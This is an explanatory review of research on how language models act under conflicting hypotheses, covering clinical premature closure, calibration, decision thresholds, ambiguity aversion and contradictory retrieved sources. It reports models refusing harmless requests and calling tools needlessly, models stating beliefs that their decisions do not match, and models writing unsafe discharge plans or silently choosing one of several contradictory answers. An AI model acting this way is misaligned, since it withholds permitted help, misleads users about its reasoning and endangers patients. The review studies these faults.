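# Training language models to act decisively while holding conflicting hypotheses

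## What is asked of a model when the evidence points both ways?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing writing, a stage they call pretraining. They then train it further with rewards. A person or an automatic checker scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People use these models to answer questions about health, law and money, and increasingly as agents, which also take actions such as running searches or editing files. In much of this work, the evidence supports more than one answer, and the model has to answer or act before more evidence can settle the question.

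A clinician seeing a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone on the right side, lack the information to say which, and order a blood count and a urine test. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* to introduce their work on training models to give several answers. Doctors do confuse the two conditions. *Ureteral Stone Mimics Appendicitis* describes a stone, stuck in the tube between kidney and bladder, that resembled appendicitis even on an ultrasound scan. In *Missed Appendicitis*, Akhavizadegan (2012) reports the reverse, an appendicitis whose symptoms all pointed to the kidney, and calls missing the condition "a lethal mistake". Waiting for certainty is dangerous in such cases, so the clinician has to act before knowing which diagnosis is right.

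A hypothesis is any explanation the evidence has not ruled out. Two rival hypotheses can both be true. *Concurrent acute appendicitis and obstructive ureterolithiasis* describes a 30-year-old man whose scan showed both appendicitis and a ureteral stone. Such cases are very rare, but they are a reason to give a small probability to "both", and to "neither".

### Belief, statement and action

Suppose a model advises on this patient. Its belief is the weight it gives each hypothesis, say 70% for appendicitis and 30% for a stone. Its statement is what it tells the doctor. Its action is what it does or recommends, such as ordering a scan or sending the patient home. Often the belief doesn't produce the statement and the action.

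In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five leading models of the time on the case of a five-year-old with three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, fever, nausea and several physical signs of appendicitis. The user asked for discharge notes prescribing oral antibiotics and a follow-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in them. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 warned of the risk but still wrote the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Physicians had written the request to trip models up, so the results show that this failure can happen, but not how often. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the notes that named appendicitis and still discharged the child.

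In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a testable meaning to a language model's "belief". They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then ask it in a separate conversation to decide what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability fully describes the model's belief, the decision should add no information beyond that probability about who is ill. As the stated probability rises, decisions should also shift steadily towards actions that make more sense if the disease is present. In their diagnostic tasks, the decisions did add information, so the models had picked up more than they reported, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that even weaker models act as if they had degrees of belief, but not necessarily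 in the form of probabilities.

Separating the layers also helps developers fix faults in a model. Yamin and colleagues point out that when a medical agent fails to ask an obvious follow-up question, its developer would like to know whether it was overconfident about the diagnosis or was treating the question as a burden on the patient. These two faults may produce the same transcript.

### Three ways to go wrong

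Premature commitment means settling on one hypothesis so early that later evidence no longer changes the course of action. Doctors call it premature closure. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia at its first step, without ordering any laboratory tests, and missed an acute leukaemia that a blood count would have pointed to.

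*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) suggests that when a model stops early with a wrong diagnosis, it often has the knowledge to reach the right one but has not seen enough evidence. The study took such cases and showed the model the evidence up to the point at which, according to the annotations, the case became decidable. The model then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of them. The remaining errors, between about a fifth and a half, need another explanation.

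The opposite fault in speech is the empty hedge. "This could be appendicitis, although a kidney stone is also possible, and every case is different" is accurate but useless to a doctor, because it gives no probabilities or recommendation. Adding words such as "likely" or "unlikely" helps less than one would hope, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do.

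Another failure is paralysis, in which the model keeps gathering information or declines altogether when the situation calls for a decision. An example is ordering a fourth round of blood tests while a patient's appendix perforates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe milder forms in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Underconfident models call external tools for tasks they could do unaided, and models refuse harmless requests because they contain a word like "kill".

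The main difficulty is that correcting one of these failures can cause another. For example, telling a model to be careful can reduce guessing but make it more likely to dither.

### What to aim for

A model might answer the doctor well by telling them that appendicitis is more likely than a stone, perhaps 70 to 30 (the figures are invented). It would recommend calling the surgeon now and getting a scan, then standing the surgeon down if the scan shows a stone and a healthy appendix. Here the model keeps weight on both hypotheses, picks the best action given those weights, and names the finding that would change its choice. It must also revise its choice if that finding appears, which is easy to promise in advance but can only be tested once the scan comes back.

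The best action is not always the one that fits the more likely hypothesis. If the odds were reversed and the chance of appendicitis were 30%, calling the surgeon could still be right, because a missed appendicitis can kill. How much confidence is enough to act, and whether a test is worth the delay, depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (*Position*, 2025) come close to this standard for what a model says. They want a model that is still unsure after looking things up to explain why it is unsure, what the options are, and what further information would help. This would prevent empty hedging, but it leaves open what the model should do in the meantime.

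The general idea is much older than computers. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how investigators grow fond of a quick explanation, as a parent does of a child, and then notice the facts that fit and neglect those that don't. The explanation becomes what he called a ruling theory. He thought that holding it "tentatively" was no protection, because the investigator is already attached to it. His remedy was to consider every available rational explanation at once, so that no single one gets all the affection. He also favored this method because the truth is often a mixture. Geologists argued over whether rivers, glaciers or the bending of the earth's crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes, and Chamberlin believed that all of them had contributed and that the real task was to measure how much.

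Chamberlin also saw a drawback. Someone who responds to every small piece of evidence may waver partway through a task, and sticking to a worse policy can be better than wavering between two better ones. In practical affairs, he thought, it is sometimes better to be "less precise and more prompt". He compared the right balance to a sailor at the helm who holds a course and is ready to turn. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects his method to a modern dispute among statisticians over whether to test a single null hypothesis or compare several models. The sequence he described, from hasty explanation to ruling theory, is recognizable in language models whether or not they feel anything like parental affection for a hypothesis.

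### Calibration and the Brier score

If a model assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, those probabilities should be accurate. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the hypotheses prove true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of having appendicitis. The model is calibrated at that level if 70 of them have it, and overconfident if only 50 do.

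Calibration alone doesn't make a model's probabilities useful for decisions. Suppose half of all patients with a particular complaint have appendicitis. Model A gives every patient a 50% chance of having it. Model B gives half of the patients a 90% chance and the other half 10%, and the outcomes match those rates. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only B helps anyone decide whom the surgeon should see first. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) makes the same point about a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and whose forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated but don't show which cases differ.

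The Brier score shows the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.25, and Model B scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The score has another useful property. Let the true chance be *p* and the reported one *q*. The expected score is

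*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honest reporting gives the lowest, and best, expected score. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule.

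Brier (1950), writing at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the original score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to discourage forecasters from trying to "play the system" instead of studying the weather. His formula added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2, twice today's scale for a yes-or-no event. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

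Current models can do far worse than a forecaster who gives every problem the same probability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. Its average stated probability was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, for a Brier score of 0.351. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of the true success rate would have scored about 0.09. The test is harsh because a model that selects problems by its own confidence will also select ones where it is overconfident. Its probabilities were still somewhat informative, since the problems it solved tended to be ones it had rated higher.

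### Verbal confidence and abstention

Those probabilities were verbal confidence, which is the probability of being right that a model states, in words or numbers, when asked. Researchers often use it because it requires no access to the model's internals. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored it for 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would go on to keep or withdraw its answer than of whether the answer was right.

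A model's confidence in one answer also doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over the others. Hu and colleagues draw this distinction between confidence and uncertainty. A model that gives appendicitis a 50% probability may put the other 50% on a kidney stone or spread it over ten conditions, and the sensible next test probably differs between the two cases.

Abstention is declining to answer or act. Handler and colleagues measured it by deleting the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and telling the models that they could abstain. On questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the five models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. A stricter instruction to abstain unless highly confident reduced Grok 3's rate from 75% to 29%, but Grok 3 then got fewer of the answerable questions right. For the other four models, the stricter instruction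 reduced wrong choices by less and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

A model can abstain on an exam question without consequence, but with the patient who has the fever, doing nothing is also a treatment decision. The model can still recommend seeing the surgeon without naming the disease, so abstaining from a diagnosis and abstaining from action should count separately.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

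Whether to hold back also depends on the kind of uncertainty, because looking things up helps only if the missing facts can be found. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that obtainable facts would remove, as when a scan can show whether there is a stone. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that no fact available now can remove. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studies it with questions such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days.

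The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than textbooks suggest. Kirchhof and colleagues show that published definitions contradict each other in a case much like this one, where a learner has only two hypotheses left, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many remain. The line also depends on the situation. Uncertainty about what a vague question means is irreducible for a model that must answer at once, but reducible for one that can ask the user. For an agent, the useful distinction is therefore whether it could ask, look up or test anything in the time it has that would tell the hypotheses apart.

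### Good probabilities, bad decisions

None of these measures of probability assesses the model's actions. A model could estimate a 70% chance of appendicitis, be perfectly calibrated over many cases, and still send every patient home without affecting its Brier score. Conversely, *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) observes that a model can act consistently with its stated probabilities when those probabilities are badly wrong.

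In Aggarwal's experiment, adding market data to a question changed how often models answered much more than it changed the probabilities they stated. Twelve models could answer the share-price question, search the web or decline, and choosing to answer counted as commitment. They committed 6.5% of the time when given the bare question and 54.0% of the time when given a professional-looking panel of market indicators, but the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 points to 7.7. A forecast of 57% is arguably hardly a commitment, and when Aggarwal counts only forecasts at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. The models given the panel still often made a forecast when declining was the right response, but most of those forecasts were close to 50%.

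Being decisive does not require being sure. A doctor who puts the chance of appendicitis at 55% can call the surgeon without hesitation, because the call would also be right at 85%. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the belief–action gap as the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief. An uncertain or even mistaken agent can therefore have a gap of zero. The researchers estimated the gap for the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid towards a locked door, in units of value inferred from its choices. After the model reasoned in writing, its actions fitted its beliefs better, although those beliefs looked less certain. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the belief they decoded from the model's internal activity became more spread out. Some of that spread may come from the decoding,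 which also became less accurate after reasoning.

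## When should an agent commit, check, compromise or decline?

To find the best action given its beliefs, an agent has to know what each mistake would cost. The simplest case has two options, answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns nothing. If the agent's probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

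This is zero or more when *p* is at least *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the decision threshold. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, the agent should answer at 50% or above. If it loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%, and at nine times it is 90%. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is zero and the agent should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way, which helps explain why models guess.

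*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this rule for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and can reject an input instead of sorting it. The penalty is 1 for an error, *t* for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. The system should reject an input when the probability it assigns to the most likely class is below 1 − *t*. The points scheme above is the same problem on a different scale, with *t* = 1/(1 + *L*). For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, which can be measured without knowing the right answers.

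All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when they contain errors. On a test where a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that reports 80% whenever its true chance is 60% will clear the 75% threshold, so it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average each time. If the model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, its developer can raise the threshold. If it is more overconfident about some kinds of answer than others, a single threshold is not enough, and the paper proposes a separate one for each class. Researchers have also tested whether language models follow the threshold implied by their own stated probabilities.

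### A bug with two possible causes

Agents usually have more options than answering and abstaining. Suppose a coding agent is looking at a bug that has cause A with probability 0.7 and cause B with probability 0.3. A patch for the right cause is worth 1, and leaving the bug alone is worth 0 for now. The agent can also run a test that reveals the cause and then apply the right patch, but running the test subtracts 0.4. The table gives the average worth of each action when a wrong patch is worth −0.2 and when it is worth −4.

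| Action | Wrong patch costs 0.2 | Wrong patch costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for A | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| Patch for B | 0.16 | −2.50 |
| Test, then patch | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

When a mistake would do little harm, the agent should patch for A straight away, because the expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.64, slightly more than the test gives. It should test first when a mistake would do serious harm, even though its belief about the bug is the same.

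The value of information is how much a check raises the agent's expected result, before subtracting the penalty for checking. If a wrong patch loses 0.2, knowing the cause raises the expected result from 0.64 to 1. The information is worth 0.36, slightly less than the 0.4 penalty for running the test, so the test is not worth running. If a wrong patch loses 4, the agent's best option without the test is to leave the bug alone, which is worth 0, so the information is worth 1.

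Testing becomes better than patching once the loss from a wrong patch exceeds a third of the gain from a right one. An agent that followed the simple threshold, which only compares patching with doing nothing, would keep patching until the loss reached 2⅓ times the gain, even though it should test. The threshold needs to account for the best alternative. If that alternative is worth *V*, the agent should commit when *p* is at least (*V* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). With the test available, *V* is 0.6, so the threshold is 67% for minor mistakes, which the agent just clears, and 92% for serious ones.

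Real tests are rarely perfect, and their value can fall quickly as they get less reliable. Suppose a test identifies the cause correctly only 60% of the time, whichever cause it is, and a wrong patch carries a penalty of 0.2. If the result points to B, the probability of A is still 61%, so the agent should still patch for A. As with the fourth round of blood tests, the test is worth nothing because it can't change what the agent does, even though it changes the agent's probabilities.

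A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.12 when a wrong patch does little harm and 0.32 when a wrong patch reduces the payoff by 4. If running the test reduces the payoff by 0.4, it isn't worth running in either case. When a wrong patch would lose 4 and the agent has no other test, it should therefore leave the bug alone. If it has several tests that reduce the payoff by different amounts, the agent must also decide which order to run them in and when to stop, which is close to a problem economists call Pandora's Box.

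A failed patch doesn't prove that the agent made a bad decision. When mistakes do little harm, patching for A is the right choice, yet it still fails three times in ten. For this reason, Helzner (2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* against scoring decisions by their outcomes, which partly depend on luck. Helzner proposes estimating how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, the average worth of an action weighted by the agent's own probabilities, on a scale from choosing at random to always taking the best option. This requires no answer key, but it depends on the statistical model behind the estimate. Like the belief–action gap, it doesn't test whether the agent's beliefs are accurate.

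### Compromises, reversible actions and delay

Suppose the agent finds a third patch that catches the bad data before it does harm, whatever the cause. This patch is a little clumsy and is worth 0.7 under either cause. It beats both patching for A (0.64) and testing (0.6), whether the penalty for a wrong patch is 0.2 or 4. The third patch is therefore the best choice, even though A is still the most likely cause.

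Calling the surgeon in the appendicitis case is a similar choice. If missing appendicitis is nine times as bad as a needless call, calling is right when the chance of appendicitis is above 10%. A good compromise has to do reasonably well under each hypothesis, which the agent can check by evaluating it under A and B separately. For example, half of the patch for A combined with half of the patch for B may fail under both.

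The figures so far allow the agent only one patch. If it can undo a patch, its prospects improve a lot. Suppose a wrong patch costs 0.2, the failure shows up at once and the agent can then patch for B. Trying A first is now worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94.

This is better than the test and the compromise, because the patch is also a test and usually fixes the bug. It only works if the agent can see when the patch has failed. If the patch just stops the error message from appearing, the agent would learn nothing and might conclude that A was the cause.

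When a wrong patch means a loss of 4, trying A first is worth −0.2 even with a second attempt, so the agent shouldn't experiment. But it may be able to reduce that loss. If most of the 4 comes from corrupted data, and making a backup, itself a loss of 0.05, would bring the loss from a wrong patch down to 0.2, then backing up and trying A is worth 0.89. The test is worth 0.6, so here the agent does better to make the step reversible than to check beforehand whether it is right.

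Whether the test is worth running can depend on how much harm the bug does in the meantime. Suppose running the test counts as a loss of 0.1 and takes three hours, and each hour with the bug adds another 0.1, for a total loss of 0.4. If the bug is in a payment system and each hour adds 0.3, the total is 1.0 and the test no longer has any advantage.

Leaving the bug alone then also carries a loss. If that loss is *D*, the threshold for acting falls to (*L* − *D*)/(1 + *L*). For example, if a wrong patch loses 4, doing nothing loses 1 and no test or compromise is available, the threshold drops from 80% to 60%. At 70% the agent should patch for A, even though it expects to lose 0.5, because waiting would lose 1. Doctors treating feverish patients are often in this position.

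On the other hand, waiting is attractive when evidence will arrive without effort. If tonight's logs will show the cause and leaving the bug overnight lowers the payoff by 0.1, waiting is worth 0.9. An agent that makes an irreversible change this afternoon gives up that option. This is a reason to be slower with irreversible steps than their immediate payoffs suggest, provided that useful evidence is coming, since delay otherwise only lowers the payoff.

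### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The 70% may be more precise than the agent's evidence justifies. Perhaps the agent has seen few bugs of this kind and can only put the probability of A between 0.5 and 0.9. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. The table shows what each action is worth at both ends of that range if a wrong patch again carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent can try only one patch, and the compromise is unavailable.

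| Action | If A has probability 0.5 | If A has probability 0.9 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for A | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Patch for B | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.96 |
| Test, then patch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

One approach judges each action by its worst case. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected worth across all the probabilities it considers possible, then picks the action whose lowest figure is highest. Here the rule selects the test, by 0.6 to 0.4. It is called maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its standard form in 1989. Helzner considers it a plausible rival standard of good decision-making, unlike theories that only describe how people choose.

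Leonard Savage had proposed a different criterion, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the gap between what an action earns and what the best available action would have earned in the same circumstances. If the true probability of A is 0.5, patching for A earns 0.2 less than testing. If it is 0.9, testing earns 0.28 less than patching. Patching for A therefore has the smaller maximum regret. Unlike maxmin, minimax regret counts how much the cautious action gives up when circumstances are better than the worst case.

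Under minimax regret, however, an option that the agent rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent discovers another patch, worth 1 if the cause is B and 0.4 if it is A. Its largest regret is 0.42, so the agent won't choose it. But at the lower end of the range the new patch is worth 0.7, which raises the regret of patching for A there from 0.2 to 0.3. The test's largest regret is still 0.28, so the agent now runs the test instead of patching for A. Many theorists count this against the criterion.

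A Bayesian would instead average over the range. If every value between 0.5 and 0.9 seems equally plausible, the average is 0.7 and patching for A is worth 0.64, as before. The width of the range then makes no difference to a single decision like this one.

The three methods give different answers here only because the agent's range for the probability of A includes two thirds, the point above which patching for A beats running the test. If the agent could narrow the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, all three would lead to the patch, and between 0.5 and 0.6 all three would lead to the test. An agent unsure of its probabilities can therefore start by finding the point where the best action changes. If its whole range lies on one side of that point, it doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute between the methods.

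### Ellsberg's urns

The dispute matters when the range does cross that point. Savage's theory of rational choice implies that a rational person acts as if they had a single probability for each event. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this with some simple bets. In one version, there are two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You win a prize if you draw red. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when the prize is for drawing black instead.

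No single set of probabilities can justify strictly preferring the first urn both times. The first preference implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and the second implies the same of black, but one of the two must come up. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and have no wish to obey Savage's axioms. They act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen. Maxmin easily explains this pattern, called ambiguity aversion, because the worst mixture for a bet on red has few red balls and the worst for a bet on black has few black balls.

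Ellsberg's description is milder than maxmin, since it mixes the best estimate with the worst case. In the bug example, the best estimate for A is 0.7 and the worst case is 0.5. If an agent gave the worst case more than a sixth of the weight, its combined estimate for A would fall below two thirds and it would run the test, so even slight ambiguity aversion can decide a close choice.

The best-known Bayesian objection came from Howard Raiffa in 1961. A bettor can flip a fair coin and bet on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads, or on black if it lands tails. This wins exactly half the time whatever the mixture, so the unknown urn needn't be any worse than the known one. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) sharpens the point with a known urn that holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Someone who bets on white from that urn wins 49% of the time,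 but betting by coin flip on the unknown urn would win 50% of the time.

The reply is that people may be unable to commit to the coin's result. Once it has landed on heads, they face a bet on one colour from an unknown urn, which is what they wanted to avoid, and they will be tempted to flip again. Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people choose after hearing both arguments. Short videos explained that the coin gives a 50% chance whatever the urn contains, but that the chance is unknown again after the flip. When the experimenter offered to flip the coin and place the bet, 37% of people who saw no video bet on white, the ambiguity-averse choice, compared with 23% of those who saw both. Without that offer, 45% of people who saw no video bet on white, compared with 58% of those who saw both. The rise from 45% to 58% could be chance. The offer's effect on people who saw both videos, 23% against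 58%, is much clearer, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that some people remain ambiguity averse after reflection but give this up when someone else will carry out the hedge for them.

Confusion explains part of the behaviour too. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports an earlier experiment by the same three researchers. Before seeing two sample draws from the unknown urn, which held green and yellow balls, participants had to say how they would bet after each possible result. The most common plan was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white, which had a 49% chance of winning, after one of each. But green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the mixture, so betting on green after one order and on yellow after the other wins half the time. Of the 27 participants,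 18 chose plans that were worse than an available alternative in this way, which none of the standard theories of ambiguity aversion allows. The sample is small, but these people were probably not applying maxmin or anything like it.

The reply to Raiffa seems weaker for a software agent. Its developer can have a random number generator pick the action and a separate program carry it out, so the agent can't reconsider. Suppose the probability of A lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Patching for either A or B is then worth only 0.16 in the worst case, while a coin flip between them is worth 0.4 whatever the cause. Ambiguity therefore does less harm to an agent that can commit to the flip. In this example the agent should still run the test, because it is worth 0.6.

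### How language models choose between the urns

Evidence on whether people are averse to ambiguity is mixed. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a survey of 39 experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the participants were ambiguity averse. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown odds. On average, their ambiguity aversion was mild. A model with ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 43% of them, and a model in which people treat all three outcomes as equally likely was the better fit for 45%.

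Language models' choices look far more uniform than people's. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won a prize, and the researchers varied the size of the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, much more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 looked neutral because its choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

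A general dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the preference for the known urn. When the odds were known, models that reasoned in writing before answering came close to maximizing their expected winnings. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the choice flipped sharply when the gamble became worth more than the sure payment. The preference for the known urn was also easy to shift. Adding a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity made it choose that urn less often, while telling it to act sad made it choose that urn slightly more often.

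The result may still overstate ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues asked only about red, and at equal odds. A model that thought red equally likely in both urns would be indifferent, and could pick the known urn to break the tie. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) asked about both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each chose the known urn for red and again for black in all 100 runs. Expecting fewer red balls in the unknown urn can't explain both choices, but tie-breaking still could, because the known urn was again split evenly and the models couldn't answer that they were indifferent.

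Putting 49 winning balls in the known urn, as Kuzmics and colleagues did, would remove the tie. A model that still preferred the known urn for both colours would be giving up a small advantage. Helzner also ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Ellsberg-style urns but, as Helzner notes, the analysis assumes expected utility and so can't detect ambiguity aversion.

The models may also be repeating a familiar answer, since many textbooks describe Ellsberg's urns, usually together with the typical human response. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's. In their experiments, larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about probabilities. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational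 answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points. The models in that study date from 2022 to 2024, and those that Tak and colleagues tested on the urns are small by current standards, so today's leading models may choose differently.

If the habit carries over to practical work, it would make agents decline too often. Suppose a wrong patch loses 1.5 and the coding agent has no test, so it should patch only if the probability of A is above 60%. An agent that puts this probability at 0.7 should patch, with an expected gain of 0.25. An agent with the same best estimate that uses the bottom of its range, 0.5, instead expects to lose 0.25 and doesn't patch.

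## What do models say when their sources contradict each other?

Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has just found. This gives the model access to facts newer than its training, but the documents don't always agree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which searches found contradictory evidence for a quarter of questions, including unambiguous ones.

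Researchers call a disagreement between a model's sources a knowledge conflict. It can arise between two documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. In May 2024, a search engine told users to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) uses this as an example of a model repeating a page that contradicted what it had learned in training. A model can compare the dates and authors of two conflicting documents, but when a document contradicts its memory, it also has to judge how reliable that memory is.

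A model's answer should depend on why its sources disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort conflicts into types and propose a response to each. If one page gives a town's population in 2010 and another gives it in 2020, the model should usually report the newer figure. If economists disagree about a tax, the model should describe the disagreement. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) hold that a system that refuses whenever its sources disagree is no better than one that ignores the disagreement.

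### Choosing one answer silently

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) planted three incompatible statements in texts of about 5,000 words and asked models a question about them, such as the capital of the invented country of Xaltruvia. No answer was correct, so a good response would have pointed out the conflict. Eight open models and two small commercial ones committed to an answer, meaning they named exactly one of the planted answers, in 82.6% of their responses. They named more than one in 14.2%, and declined or expressed uncertainty in 3.1%.

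Repetition had the most consistent influence on which candidate won. When the statements were grouped at the start of an unrelated text, stating one of them five times multiplied its odds by 63 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.3 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. That would raise a candidate's chance from one in three to 97% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger. Repetition is good evidence when independent sources agree, but here the researchers had only inserted the same claim again. The models also consistently preferred some of the made-up names to others, though the names were not evidence for any candidate.

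The paper's abstract also lists a bias towards recent statements, but its detailed results show no general bias of this kind. In several models, coming last helped a candidate a great deal when it was near the end of the whole text. When all three candidates were together at the start, coming last hurt a candidate in some of the same models.

Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did much better in a pilot with 50 texts. They consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to pick a single answer. However, a follow-up by the same researchers makes it doubtful that better models solve the problem. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two different names for the same person, such as a newspaper's editor, in collections of news articles. GPT-5.2, the newest of the 12 models, never reported both names in 2,400 tests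 with about 1,000 words of text, and did so in 13 of 2,400 tests with about 25,000 words.

The prompt explains part of this. Östling and Kurfalı told models to answer with only the full name, and they set reasoning models to their lowest level of effort. A model that gives one name under that instruction is arguably just obeying. But when the researchers removed the instruction in a smaller set of tests, models still left most of the conflicts unmentioned. The same paper cites work in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them, so models can often detect a conflict that they don't mention during an ordinary task.

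The language of a document also affected the choice. The researchers swapped the languages of the two names, kept everything else the same, and counted how often the choice followed the language. Most models were less likely to choose a name that appeared in Russian, although they could find such names when there was no competing name. They also tended to favour names in the language of the question, so two people who ask about the same documents in different languages may get different answers.

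In *Conflict Blindness*, a talk on both studies, Kurfalı (2026) contrasts this fault with hallucination, in which nothing in the documents supports the answer. With this fault, part of the evidence does support the answer, so a reader who checks it against a cited source will find nothing wrong.

Public chatbots make a milder version of the mistake. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that on questions where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. Pages on English and Scottish rules can differ without contradicting each other because each is right about its own nation, so an answer has to say which nation its rule applies to.

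### Scoring a report on conflicting evidence

Liu and colleagues built ConflictScore to measure this fault in longer answers. A language model splits an answer into single claims, then labels whether each document supports, contradicts or doesn't affect each claim. The first score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second score divides the number of documents that contradict a claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the result over the claims. Lower is better for both scores.

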